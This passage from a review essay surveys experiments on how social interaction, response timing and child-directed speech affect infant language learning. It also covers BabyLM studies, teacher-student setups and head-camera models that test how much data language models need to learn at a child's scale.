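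Kuhl later proposed that the social brain gates language learning. As *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes the idea, infants learn from statistical patterns in speech, while a partner keeps them alert, guides their attention and gives them the right information at the right time. If this is correct, infants may learn little from speech that isn't addressed to them.

Babies do learn some things from recordings. In 1996, Saffran, Aslin and Newport found that eight-month-olds could pick out the words of a made-up language after two minutes of synthetic speech without pauses. That language had only four words, while the Mandarin sessions contained tens of thousands of syllables of natural speech. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* gives two examples with richer material. Infants of eight to ten months regained the ability to tell faces of another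 race apart after three weeks of daily videos, and twelve-month-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD their parents played at home.

### Company and conversation on a screen

In 2018, Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl returned to the Mandarin videos and let nine-month-olds start them by touching the screen, either alone or with another baby. The babies with a partner later had a more mature brain response to the Mandarin sounds, according to UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018). The partner knew no Mandarin, so couldn't have taught any. The researchers concluded that a partner helps babies learn by making them more alert and excited. Because this study measured brain responses and the 2003 experiment measured head turns, we can't tell how much of a live speaker's advantage company alone would provide.

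The company of cartoon characters may help too. In *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers' Word Learning*, Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran (2026) had 44 children aged three to five watch animated classmates on a tablet, then taught the children new words. Watching a friendly group supported their learning, although the classmates couldn't respond.

Experiments with video chat test whether a partner has to be in the room or only has to respond. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013), in *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*, taught new verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. For example, an experimenter turned a toy and said she was "meeping" it. One group met her in person and another talked with her over video chat. According to *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*, the third group, a yoked control, watched a recording of her chatting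 with another child, so her pauses and replies didn't fit anything they did. In the test, two clips played side by side and a voice asked which one showed meeping. Only the toddlers taught in person or over video chat learned the verbs.

A larger experiment got a different result. In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) assigned 176 toddlers to a speaker who was either in the room or on a screen, and who either responded to them or followed a fixed script. The speaker put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a clear bin. She looked into one container and said, "I see a modi!" The child later had to choose the modi from two real objects. The 24-month-olds learned the word only from a responsive speaker in the room. The 30-month-olds also learned it from an unresponsive speaker in the room. Neither age group learned it from the screen, even when the speaker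 responded.

The task may explain the difference. The toddlers in Roseberry's experiment saw the action while they heard the verb, and saw it on a screen again in the test. In the later experiment, toddlers had to work out from the speaker's gaze which object she meant, then apply what they had learned on a screen to objects in the room. They also had no time to get used to her on the screen. In an earlier study that Troseth and colleagues describe, two-year-olds talked and played with a person on live video for five minutes, then followed her directions to find a hidden object about as well as if she had been in the room. So a responsive partner on a screen can help, but toddlers may first have to discover that she can see and hear them.

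### Replies to babbling

The timing of a reply can matter even when the reply contains no language. In *Social interaction shapes babbling*, Goldstein, King and West (2003) studied eight-month-olds playing with their mothers. The mothers behaved as usual in the first and last of three ten-minute periods. In the middle period, half of the mothers smiled at their babies, moved closer and touched them as soon as the babies made a sound. The other mothers did the same things on cue from an experimenter, who matched the timing to another baby's sounds. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported that the mothers were told not to talk.

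The babies who got immediate responses made more sounds and more mature ones, with fuller voicing and quicker transitions between consonants and vowels. The yoked babies received as much affection but didn't change, so the difference came from the timing of the affection. Imitation can't explain the difference either, since the mothers' responses gave the babies no sounds to copy. But the babies may already have been able to make these sounds and become more willing to try them.

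Goldstein and Schwade (2008), in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, tested whether babies learned specific sound patterns. They asked mothers of 9.5-month-olds to say either long vowels or words that alternated consonants and vowels. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, babies who heard the vowels right after babbling produced more full vowels, and those who heard the words right after babbling produced more syllables with a consonant and a vowel. Babies who heard their mothers' speech at unrelated times learned neither pattern. Well-timed speech therefore changed the kinds of sounds babies made as well as how much they babbled.

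A machine can also give babies well-timed responses. In *Did I just do that?* (Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues, 2021), an iPad showed colourful shapes whenever a six-month-old made a sound, and the babies made sounds more often within five minutes. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* reports a similar rise within three minutes when a non-human agent imitated young infants. Babies seem to enjoy having an effect on something, whether or not it is a person. Both experiments measured how often babies vocalised, so they don't show that a responsive screen can teach sounds or words.

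Timing also affects word learning. In 2017, Reed, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff asked 38 mothers to teach their two-year-olds two new verbs, and phoned each mother while she was teaching one of them. The children learned the verb that their mothers taught without interruption but not the other, although they heard both about equally often. The call interrupted the exchange between mother and child without making the examples any worse.

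### Whether child-directed speech helps

As Golinkoff and colleagues (2015) point out, adults who use child-directed speech usually also respond to the child, so only an experiment can separate the benefits of the speech from those of the response. Many experiments start by testing whether babies prefer to listen to child-directed speech. In the largest test so far, published in 2020, 67 laboratories in the ManyBabies Consortium played recordings of North American English to 2,329 infants aged 3 to 15 months and measured how long they listened. The infants preferred child-directed speech by 0.35 standard deviations, about half the average of 0.67 in earlier publications.

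The preference was stronger in older infants and in those growing up with North American English. Byers-Heinlein and colleagues found that it was equally strong overall in bilingual and monolingual infants. Among bilingual infants learning North American English, those who heard more of it had a stronger preference. Experience therefore seems to strengthen the preference, though infants from other language backgrounds also had it to some degree.

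A preference for child-directed speech is useful to infants only if it leads them to learn more. A group of 21 laboratories followed up more than 300 of the ManyBabies infants at 18 and 24 months and found no relation between how strongly they had preferred child-directed speech and how many words they knew. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because an infant's measured preference often changes from one test to the next and so can't predict much.

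Experiments that measure learning itself give more support to the idea that child-directed speech helps infants learn. Thiessen, Hill and Saffran (2005) played nonsense sentences to infants of about seven months. The only clue to where one word ended and the next began was which syllables tended to follow each other. Infants picked out the words when the speaker used the melody of child-directed speech, but not when she spoke the same sentences as if to an adult. Singh and colleagues reported in 2009 that infants of seven and a half months recognised words a day after hearing them in child-directed speech, but not after hearing them in adult-directed speech.

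Older children depend less on child-directed speech to learn words. In an experiment described in *Look Who's Talking NOW!*, 21-month-olds as a group learned the names of new objects only from child-directed speech. Those with larger vocabularies also learned from ordinary speech, as did 27-month-olds. Child-directed speech may therefore save the most data early on, when children know few words that can help them recognise new ones.

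These experiments don't show whether child-directed speech provides better examples or only holds a baby's attention. A computer program can help separate these explanations, because it processes dull speech as thoroughly as lively speech. Kuhl and colleagues cite a program that learned vowel categories better from child-directed speech. But in 2015, Martin and colleagues compared a much wider range of sounds in recordings of 22 Japanese mothers and found that their consonants and vowels were slightly harder to tell apart when they spoke to their children than when they spoke to an adult. The melody and slow pace may still help babies listen or find words, but adults don't always pronounce sounds more clearly for them.

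### Learning words from other people's conversations

Children can learn words from speech that isn't directed at them. In Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan (2001), two-and-a-half-year-olds who watched one adult teach another a new object name or verb learned it as well as children whom the adult taught directly. Children just over two learned object names this way, but not verbs. In later experiments, Akhtar found that two-year-olds could learn a name by overhearing even with an interesting toy to distract them, and Floor and Akhtar (2006) found that 18-month-olds could do so too.

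The overheard speech in these experiments was unusually easy to learn from, because an adult repeated one new word in a quiet room with the object or action in plain view. At home, conversations overlap and are often about things the child can't see. The experiments show that toddlers can learn a word without a partner's attention, but they don't measure how much children learn from the hours of talk around them. Evidence from Tseltal infants suggests that much younger children can learn from everyday adult conversation.

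Children may benefit from watching a conversation as well as from taking part in one. O'Doherty, Troseth and colleagues (2011) taught toddlers of about 30 months the name of an object. The toddlers learned best when they took part in a two-way exchange with the speaker or watched her have one with another adult, and watching worked on video too. The toddlers who only watched got no replies, so they can't have benefited from the speaker fitting examples to what they did. Seeing one person respond to another may have shown them what the speaker meant, or made them more interested.

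### Signals that someone is teaching

In 2009, the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that human infants are born ready to learn from teachers, a theory they called natural pedagogy. An adult signals that she means to teach by making eye contact, speaking in a child-directed voice or taking turns with the infant. According to the theory, the infant then expects her to refer to something, and so follows her gaze. The infant also assumes that whatever she shows applies widely. If she demonstrates how to open a box, for instance, the infant assumes that other boxes of that kind open the same way and that other people know this too.

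Such an assumption could greatly reduce the data a child needs. A child who sees one nut crack open under a stone can't be sure that other nuts will do the same. If she assumes the demonstration is meant to teach her about nuts in general, one example is enough, but she will sometimes generalise too far.

Studies of gaze following and memory provided evidence for the theory. Senju and Csibra (2008) showed six-month-olds a video of a woman turning towards one of two toys. The infants followed her gaze if she had first looked at them or spoken in a child-directed voice, but not if something else had drawn their attention to her head. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) showed nine-month-olds an object that an adult either pointed out to them or merely reached for. Infants who saw the object pointed out were more likely to notice afterwards that it had changed, while those who saw the adult reach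 for it were more likely to notice that it had moved. A lasting feature such as shape is more useful than location for learning about a kind of object.

Later teams have failed to reproduce important parts of this. Szufnarowska and colleagues found in 2014 that six-month-olds also followed an adult's gaze after she shivered, which attracts attention but isn't a signal to a child. Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett reported in 2018 that six-month-olds followed the gaze of a person in the room whether or not she had first signalled to them. In 2019, Silverstein and colleagues failed twice to repeat the memory experiment. But Hernik and Broesch (2019) got a result like Senju and Csibra's. Infants of five to seven months in Vanuatu followed a woman's gaze after child-directed speech but not after adult-directed speech.

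Eye contact and a lively voice clearly attract infants' attention. There is much less evidence that infants take these cues as a sign of teaching, or generalise further because of them. The evidence that children make this kind of inference is better for preschoolers. In a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman, an adult touched some paper clips with a block, and the clips stuck to it. For some children she did this by accident, for others on purpose, and for others expressly to show them. The children then got identical-looking blocks that didn't work. Four-year-olds kept trying the new blocks longest if she had been showing them what the first one did. All of the children had seen a block pick up paper clips once, but the ones she was teaching apparently concluded that all such blocks would do the same.

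### What a teacher leaves out

Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) tested whether children also learn from what a teacher doesn't show. They built a toy from plastic pipes. It squeaked when someone pulled out a tube, and it also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror. They gave it to 85 children aged four and five, in four groups. An adult told the first group that she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak. With the second group, she did the same but broke off right after the squeak, saying she had to do something else. With the third group, she made the toy squeak as if by accident. She showed the fourth group nothing.

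The children whose teacher had finished her lesson played almost only with the squeaker. One demonstration had taught them about the squeaker, which children who saw no demonstration had to discover for themselves. But they tried fewer other actions than children in the other groups and found fewer of the toy's other functions.

Simple arithmetic shows why this is a reasonable response. Suppose that a child thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the toy does something else, and that a teacher who knew about it would show it four times out of five. After a complete lesson without it, the chance falls to

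0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

The child then has little reason to look for other functions. If the adult found the squeak by accident, the fact that she showed nothing else is not evidence that the toy does nothing else, and the chance that it has another function stays at 50 percent. Roughly the same is true if she broke off before she could finish. When the teacher is thorough, inferring that there is nothing more to find saves the child many pointless attempts. In this experiment the inference misled the children, because the adult left out three functions.

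The interrupted lesson makes this the clearest evidence that children use the reason for a teacher's choice. Both lessons had the same squeak, eye contact and friendly introduction, so a better example or more attention can't easily explain why children explored less after the full one. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching her teach an adult. The same explanation fits, because a teacher may leave out what she thinks an adult already knows, but another child probably knows about as little as the onlooker.

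Children can also adjust to a poor teacher. Gweon and colleagues (2014) let six- and seven-year-olds find out everything a toy did before they watched a teacher demonstrate one function. The children rated her lower if the toy had other functions that she had left out. When she then showed them one function of a new toy, the children who had seen her leave functions out explored it more than children whose teacher had shown everything, because they had learned not to assume that the toy did only what she showed.

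### Benefits a machine could share

Most of these experiments gave every child a fixed amount of exposure and tested whether the child had learned anything. Babies learned nothing measurable from the Mandarin recordings, even though the recordings contained 50% more syllables than the live sessions. This result doesn't show whether babies would need twice as much recorded speech to match what they learned from a live speaker, or a thousand times as much. To find out, researchers would have to keep adding recorded sessions until the babies caught up, if they ever did.

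Even a large ratio would not mean that live interaction could reduce a language model's data needs as much. A live partner may teach a baby more than a television does partly by keeping the baby alert, but a model wouldn't benefit from this because it already processes every token it receives in training. A partner could still help a model by giving it better examples or by choosing examples that address its mistakes.

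To learn from a teacher's choices as preschoolers do, a model would also need to judge what the teacher knew and could have shown. Text reflects such choices, since people who write instructions usually leave out what they think the reader doesn't need. But writers also leave things out because of ignorance, haste or a wish to mislead, and a model that treated every omission as a lesson would make the same mistake the children made with the squeaking toy.

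## Language models trained on a child's amount of language

Language models can help test whether child-directed speech contains better examples or only holds a baby's attention, because researchers can run experiments on them that they can't run on babies. They can train identical models on different texts to measure the effect of the text, or different models on the same text to measure the effect of the algorithm.

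### The BabyLM rules

Most of this work follows the rules of the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023. Competitors can use at most 100 million words of text, or 10 million in a smaller track, and may change almost anything else. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 32 models. The organisers supply a corpus of about 100 million words for competitors who don't want to collect their own. About 29 million words come from CHILDES, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from an encyclopedia in simple English and 9 million from conversations between adults.

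In the first two years, competitors could train a model on the same text as many times as they liked, and in 2024 the models that made more passes did better. Since 2025, the rules have allowed only about ten passes, or up to a billion words in the larger track, counting repeats. Bazin and colleagues object that even ten passes are unrealistic, because a child hears each sentence once. They add that the organisers gave no evidence for their earlier argument that people can return to remembered speech. The 2026 round keeps the limit and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

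The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50 percent. EWoK uses similar pairs to test knowledge of the everyday world. In another test, the model has to keep track of which objects are in which box. Models are also tested on GLUE, a set of reading comprehension tasks, after extra training on up to 10,000 labelled examples per task. The organisers also score how closely models resemble people, for example in which words are hard for them to predict and how they form the past tense of made-up verbs.

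### Same text, different algorithm

GPT-BERT, designed by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won the 2024 round. GPT models predict each word from the words before it, while BERT models fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. GPT-BERT trains a single network on both tasks. It predicts a hidden word from the position just before it, which is also where a GPT model predicts the next word, so the same network can do both. Filling in hidden words may help the model learn more from repeated passes over the same text, because each pass hides different words.

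The 2024 victory doesn't show how much the design helped, since Charpentier and Samuel also changed the text. Only a third of their training data came from the BabyLM corpus. The rest was educational web pages and text written by a larger model. For the 2025 round, however, the organisers trained GPT-BERT and GPT-2 on the same BabyLM text for ten passes each. They made three versions of GPT-BERT with different mixtures of the two tasks, and tested each version both ways. The best of the three scored as follows, averaged over the tests of language and knowledge:

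| Training text | GPT-2 | GPT-BERT, predicting the next word | GPT-BERT, filling in blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 49.1 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| 100 million words | 55.4 | 60.2 | 63.0 |

GPT-BERT did slightly better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. By this measure, a better algorithm cut the data needed at least tenfold.

Part of that saving may come from tuning. The organisers describe GPT-2 as a naive baseline, and they trained it with much smaller batches of text and a learning rate 140 times lower than GPT-BERT's. GPT-BERT also combines several changes to the network, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. GPT-BERT didn't consistently resemble people more than GPT-2 did. With 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 19.8 for human likeness, against 18.9 for the best version of GPT-BERT.

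In 2025, no new entry in the 100-million-word track matched GPT-BERT on the language tests. The closest challenge entry scored 58.4 using diffusion, which trains a model to restore text with varying amounts hidden. In the 10-million-word track, a model that more often hid the words it found hardest scored 58.3, a point above GPT-BERT. Other changes that helped were less obviously about learning. One team split words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, instead of frequent strings of letters, and reported improvements of about 20 percent on EWoK and 40 percent on tracking objects.

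### Where small models match large ones

GPT-BERT had the highest language scores in the 100-million-word track, and some models in that track did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. A child's amount of text is therefore enough for an artificial network to learn this kind of grammar, which removes most of the difference in how much data children and networks need. When Warstadt and colleagues introduced BLiMP in 2020, individual people chose the intended sentence about 89 percent of the time.

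BLiMP is an easy test of grammar, though, because a model only has to rank two sentences, not produce them as a child does. Bazin and colleagues also cite the objection that people can tell whether a single sentence is grammatical without seeing the alternative. A model can pass BLiMP and still produce the nonsense that Frank described.

The small models fell short of both people and the large Llama model on GLUE, and on EWoK they were at best a few points above guessing. A child can learn that a ball rolls off a sloping table by watching it happen, but a model trained only on text can learn this only if somebody wrote about it, and parents rarely mention what both they and the child can see. Because the model's data lack much of what a child's data contain, its poor world knowledge is weak evidence against its algorithm.

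The models are also much worse than children at learning something new from instructions. Most 13-year-olds can learn a card game from a short explanation. The organisers wanted to replace the extra training for GLUE with a few examples in the prompt, but gave up because models trained on so little text couldn't reliably use them. They cite a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, which found that the parts of a network responsible for this ability form only after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 25 to 50 times the language a 13-year-old has received.

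Small models also have trouble judging conversation. Askari and colleagues tested whether they could recognise replies that break its ordinary rules, for instance by being false or off the subject. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million but much worse than children. The models had the most trouble judging whether a reply gave the right amount of information.

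### Same algorithm, different text

If children learned efficiently because of the text of child-directed speech, a model should learn more from that text than from an equal amount of other text. In 2021, Huebner and colleagues seemed to find something close to this. They trained BabyBERTa, a model with 5 million parameters, on 5 million words of child-directed speech. On a grammar test called Zorro, it equalled RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters and was trained on 30 billion words, 6,000 times as many.

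But Zorro is a version of BLiMP that uses only words found in CHILDES, so it suits a model trained on CHILDES. The models in the comparison also differed in both size and training text. In 2024, Feng, Goodman and Frank trained models of the same design on child-directed speech, Wikipedia, the BabyLM corpus and artificial conversations. Those trained on child-directed speech did slightly worse than the others on Zorro. They were much worse at judging which words have similar meanings, as Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*.

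Experiments on how models learn to form English questions also disagree. To turn "The boy who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first "is" would say "Is the boy who tall is happy?" In 2023, Yedetore and colleagues trained models on 9.6 million words of CHILDES and found that they preferred the wrong rule. In the same year, Mueller and Linzen found that small models needed about a tenth as much text to move towards the right kind of rule when the text was child-directed speech rather than Wikipedia or web pages. However, they then trained their models on examples of the task, which Yedetore and colleagues did not do in their main test. Mueller and Linzen's result is the best evidence that the text of child-directed speech can reduce the amount of data needed, but it concerns only one aspect of grammar.

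Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, compared CHILDES and Wikipedia in English and French, with 2.5 million words of each. BabyBERTa's scores show that the better text depends on the test:

| Test | English CHILDES | English Wikipedia | French CHILDES | French Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of subject and verb | 58.8 | 50.3 | 59.5 | 51.0 |
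| Whether one sentence follows from another | 55.7 | 61.7 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 23.4 | 45.6 | 22.9 | 30.2 |

Guessing scores 50 on the test of agreement, so the models trained on Wikipedia had learned almost nothing about it, while those trained on child-directed speech from CHILDES had learned a little. But when Binyamin and Sulem used text that was half English and half French, the English result reversed, with the CHILDES models scoring 53.9 and the Wikipedia models 63.1. The earlier advantage of child-directed speech therefore probably doesn't come from something basic about how adults talk to children.

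Word frequency may explain part of the advantage of child-directed speech. A model does better on sentences made of words it has seen often, and everyday verbs are more common in speech to children than in an encyclopedia. In a 2025 study, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues built a separate agreement test for each training text and matched the tests for how common their words were in the corresponding text. On these tests, models trained on child-directed speech no longer had an advantage.

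### Why grammar and meaning come apart

Child-directed speech is repetitive and uses short sentences. In the texts that Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) used in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, sentences to children averaged 4.6 words, compared with 9.3 in adult conversation and 20.4 in books and newspapers. The proportion of two-word combinations that were distinct was about a third of Wikipedia's. Training on the same short patterns repeatedly should help a model learn how simple sentences work.

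Repetition is less useful for learning what words mean from text alone. A toddler who can see a cup and a table understands "Put it over there", but the sentence teaches a text-only model almost nothing about cups. An encyclopedia teaches the model more because it describes cups in words. The same sentence can therefore be much better data for a child than for a model, which limits what any of these comparisons can show about children.

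Verbs are a partial exception. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues trained separate GPT-2 models on 10 million words of child-directed speech, adult conversation, general written English or Wikipedia. They tested each model on unseen sentences from its own kind of text, such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool", each paired with a copy that had a different verb. The model trained on child-directed speech preferred the original verb 92.9 percent of the time.

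The researchers then shuffled the words within each training sentence, which destroyed word order but kept the same words together. The model's accuracy on child-directed speech fell by 13 points. The drop was about the same for adult conversation, but 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia and 3.2 points larger for general written English. So models depend slightly less on word order when they learn verbs from conversation than from written text, whether or not anyone is talking to a child. You and colleagues had earlier credited child-directed speech with a special advantage for learning verbs, but they used a simpler kind of model and only 32 verbs.

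The models learned in a slightly different order depending on the training text. After one pass through child-directed speech, a model chose the right verb almost 80 percent of the time but scored below 60 percent on agreement. With written text, grammar scores caught up sooner. The verb and grammar tests differ in difficulty, so these results don't show that a child would learn verb meanings before grammar for the same reason.

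### Training on one child's words

CHILDES combines conversations from many families, but a real child mostly hears one household. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose young children wore head-mounted cameras. The family with the most data supplied about 725,000 tokens, and all 20 together supplied 2.8 million. Both amounts are far less than the children had heard.

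GPT-2 scored 58 percent on Zorro after training on the largest family's speech, and 67 percent after training on all the families' speech. Its word-similarity scores also improved, but their correlation with human judgements reached only 0.15. It stayed at chance on world knowledge. GPT-BERT, trained on the same speech from all the families, also scored 67 percent on Zorro. GPT-BERT's advantage at 10 million words may therefore appear only above some minimum amount of text, though the two comparisons used different tests.

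Models trained on different families' speech scored several points apart even when the amounts of speech were similar. Feng and colleagues looked for features of the speech that could explain this, and found that varied grammar and more exchanges between child and caregiver tended to go with better scores. They examined 175 features in only 25 training sets, many of which overlapped, so some of these links could be due to chance. They also found that the probabilities a model gave to words predicted when children learn those words no better than a count of how often each word occurs.

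Feng and Frank (2026) followed up in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* with equal amounts of text, 100,000 words from each of 16 children. They trained nine models per child and tested every model on new speech from every household. Each household's models predicted that household's speech best, by an average of 0.77 bits per word, which means they gave the words about 1.7 times (2^0.77) as much probability.

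Words that had not occurred in a model's training text made up 6 percent of the test but accounted for 95 percent of this advantage. Many were probably names or household terms, whose spelling a model can partly guess from similar words. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words ranked the households in almost the same order. There was little sign that some households provided generally better lessons in grammar.

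Mixing speech from more households, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, helped a model predict speech from the whole group but didn't clearly improve its grammar. Most of the improvement came from the mixture being more like the test data. With so little text, a model does best on whatever resembles its training text, which explains many of the conflicting results about child-directed speech.

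Feng and Frank also compared training on real speech with training on conversations that GPT-4 wrote for an imaginary two-year-old. Models trained on real speech usually scored better on Zorro, while those trained on the artificial conversations often did better on word similarity. Much of the difference in grammar scores came from one topic, the use of words such as "any" and "ever".

The neural network also learns poorly at this scale. With standard settings, GPT-2 needed between 800,000 and 1.6 million words of real speech before it predicted new speech better than the counting program. Better settings halved that. By Frank's estimates, children in talkative homes hear that many words in a month or two. It is hard to say how much better an infant does over the same period, because nobody can measure the probabilities she gives to words.

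### Starting with easy text

Parents use longer sentences as their children grow, and schools teach addition before algebra. Many BabyLM teams have tried to copy this with curriculum learning, which means training a model on text in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. They have ranked text by sentence length, variety of words and grammatical complexity. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in 2025, but over the years these hand-made orders have not consistently improved scores.

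However, some studies have found that the order of the training data matters. Salhan and colleagues found in 2024 that some orders based on child development helped models trained on child-directed speech in five languages. In another study, models with fewer than 200 million parameters benefited from moving from simplified to ordinary text, while larger ones did better when the two were mixed. Feng, Goodman and Frank found that arranging conversations by the age of the child made little difference, but shuffling the sentences within each conversation, so that replies no longer followed questions, made the models worse.

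Ordering training examples according to the model's current state has worked better. In 2025, Fysikoudi and colleagues repeatedly selected the text that their model predicted least well. Schoenegger and colleagues grouped examples by how strongly each one influenced the model's predictions. Charpentier and colleagues note that the benefit came from grouping examples with a similar degree of influence or uncertainty, which made training more stable, and didn't depend on going from easy to hard.

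This fits the experiments with people, in which choices worked best for the learner who made them. A parent or engineer who fixes the order of material in advance can't know what the learner will find hard later, but a model can estimate this roughly by measuring its own uncertainty. Measuring it takes extra computation, though, and the improvements are far too small to explain a 100,000-fold gap. Bazin and colleagues point out that such methods may have no counterpart in how infants learn.

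### A student with a Llama teacher

In 2025, BabyLM added a track in which a student model can learn from a teacher model. The student can receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and can produce at most 100 million words of its own. The teacher must be a Llama model from a short list, with at most 8 billion parameters, or another model with fewer than a billion. It can correct the student, grade it or write new text in response, but the student has no access to the teacher's parameters or the probabilities it assigns to words.

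The organisers built a baseline to show how this might work. The student was a small GPT-2, and the teacher was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They divided the BabyLM corpus into 20 parts and used one in each round of training:

- The student read the first 256 tokens of a passage and wrote a continuation.
- Llama rewrote the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant. If it made no sense, Llama wrote a new one.
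- The student made seven passes over the passages with Llama's corrections.
- It then made two more passes with a method that raises the probability of Llama's version and lowers that of its own.

Charpentier and colleagues found that scores were generally higher in the text-only track. Some of the results make it easier to see why:

| Model | Source of training | Language and knowledge tests | Human likeness |
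|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | text only | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2 with Llama's corrections | text and teacher | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| BLM, the winning entry | text and teacher | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-BERT, equal mixture, filling in blanks | text only | 62.7 | 24.2 |

The most useful comparison is between GPT-2 with and without a teacher, because the student has the same design in both cases. GPT-2 scored slightly lower on language and slightly higher on resemblance to people when Llama corrected it. Most of the text-only track's lead came from GPT-BERT, which had a better design. So this teacher didn't make up for a weaker algorithm, but the results don't show that having a teacher is harmful.

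BLM, a language model by Martins and colleagues, learned by continuing stories from their beginnings. Another language model, Llama, graded each continuation for readability, coherence and creativity, and training then made highly graded continuations more likely. With fewer than a million words of interaction, BLM improved about as much at coherent storytelling and keeping track of objects as it would have from 100 million words of ordinary text. Its grammar stayed at its earlier level.

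That is about a hundredfold reduction in words, but it was measured on the skill the teacher graded, and it leaves out the trillions of words used to train Llama, which gave the grades. Even so, the result shows that feedback on a learner's own attempts can teach far more per word than additional reading.

Ma and colleagues reported another success in 2025. Their student model, a GPT-2, alternated between ordinary training and trying to continue a text. A more advanced copy of the model wrote its own continuation for comparison. The student model received a higher reward when its continuation looked like it came from a model that had trained for longer. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues report that the student model learned to predict a set of test words better than models trained only on text.

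### When practice doesn't carry over

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues tested conversation more directly by training a model on 10 million words of three-turn exchanges between children and caregivers, with the speakers labelled. In one test, the model had to tell a child's real reply from a random reply of the same length. It succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the organisers' interactive baseline, which had trained on about ten times as much text. But on BLiMP it scored 56 percent, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

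The researchers then trained it on about 245,000 tokens to prefer real replies to random ones. This raised its score on new conversations to 68 percent. When Llama, rather than real children, wrote the preferred replies, the score rose only to 65 percent. Llama's imitation of a child was more grammatical and varied than real children's speech, but less like what children say.

They also tried training with rewards. The model replied to a caregiver, and a program scored the reply in one of four ways: by how closely its wording matched Llama's reply, by how closely its meaning did, by another model's grade, or by the probability Llama gave it. None of these rewards improved the model's choice of replies or made a real difference to its grammar. Training was sometimes unstable, and the researchers hadn't searched for the best settings, so this is stronger evidence against these particular rewards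 than against rewards in general.

Other teams have had similar results with more natural kinds of feedback. In 2025, Nikolaus and Fourtassi rewarded a model for sentences that a parent would be unlikely to answer with a question like "What do you mean?" The model's own sentences became more grammatical, but its scores on grammar tests hardly changed. Stöpler and colleagues had one model summarise a passage so that another could answer a question about it. The first model changed how it wrote, but its test scores didn't improve.

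In most of these experiments, interaction improved little beyond the behaviour it rewarded. Children may learn more broadly from interaction, because a child who asks for a biscuit and gets one learns something about the word, a social rule and where the biscuits are. But nobody has shown that correction alone gives children a general command of grammar either.

### What a scripted teacher leaves out

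Supporters of the data-and-interaction account can reasonably object that Llama is a poor substitute for a parent. It can't respond to what the student is looking at or wants, because the student model has no sight or desires. Llama corrects sentences taken from films and encyclopedias, and neither model has a goal that depends on the exchange, whereas a toddler who says "more" and gets the wrong food finds out at once that something went wrong. The weaker results from Llama's imitation of children's replies support this objection, because they show that an artificial partner can lack something useful that real conversation provides.

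The track also lacks a yoked control, in which a second student would read the corrections written for the first. This control would be easy to add and would show whether Llama's corrections help because they are well-written text or because they address the student's own mistakes.

But the competition has given the algorithm account its clearest support so far. In all three rounds, the best results on the language tests came mainly from new designs or new training tasks. GPT-BERT achieved its tenfold saving without a parent, a body or better text. Differences in computation don't explain the results well either, since computation and score weren't strongly related in the text-only tracks.

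Those results show that artificial networks can learn more from the same words, but not that the brain uses a similar algorithm. GPT-BERT fills in a blank using the words that come after it, which a listener hasn't heard yet. Competitors have also spent three years improving networks for text but only one year on interaction, in a track that had four teams. And the tests give more weight to grammar than to conversation, so they favour whichever method is best at learning grammar from text.

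## Models trained on infants' video, and artificial agents that explore

A model trained only on text gets no images of the cup that a parent is talking about. To add visual information, researchers have trained networks on video and speech recorded by cameras that infants wore on their heads. This comes close to giving an ordinary model the same data as a child.

### One child's head camera

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 percent of the child's waking hours. They paired 37,500 transcribed utterances with 600,000 video frames.

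Their model has two networks, one that turns a frame into a list of numbers and one that does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less alike if they don't. A ball is often in view when somebody says "ball", so the list for that word gradually grows similar to the lists for pictures of balls.

In the test, the model got a word and four frames from the child's surroundings and had to pick the matching frame. It was right 61.6 percent of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the utterances before training, the score fell to 26.7 percent. CLIP, a model of the same kind trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7 percent.

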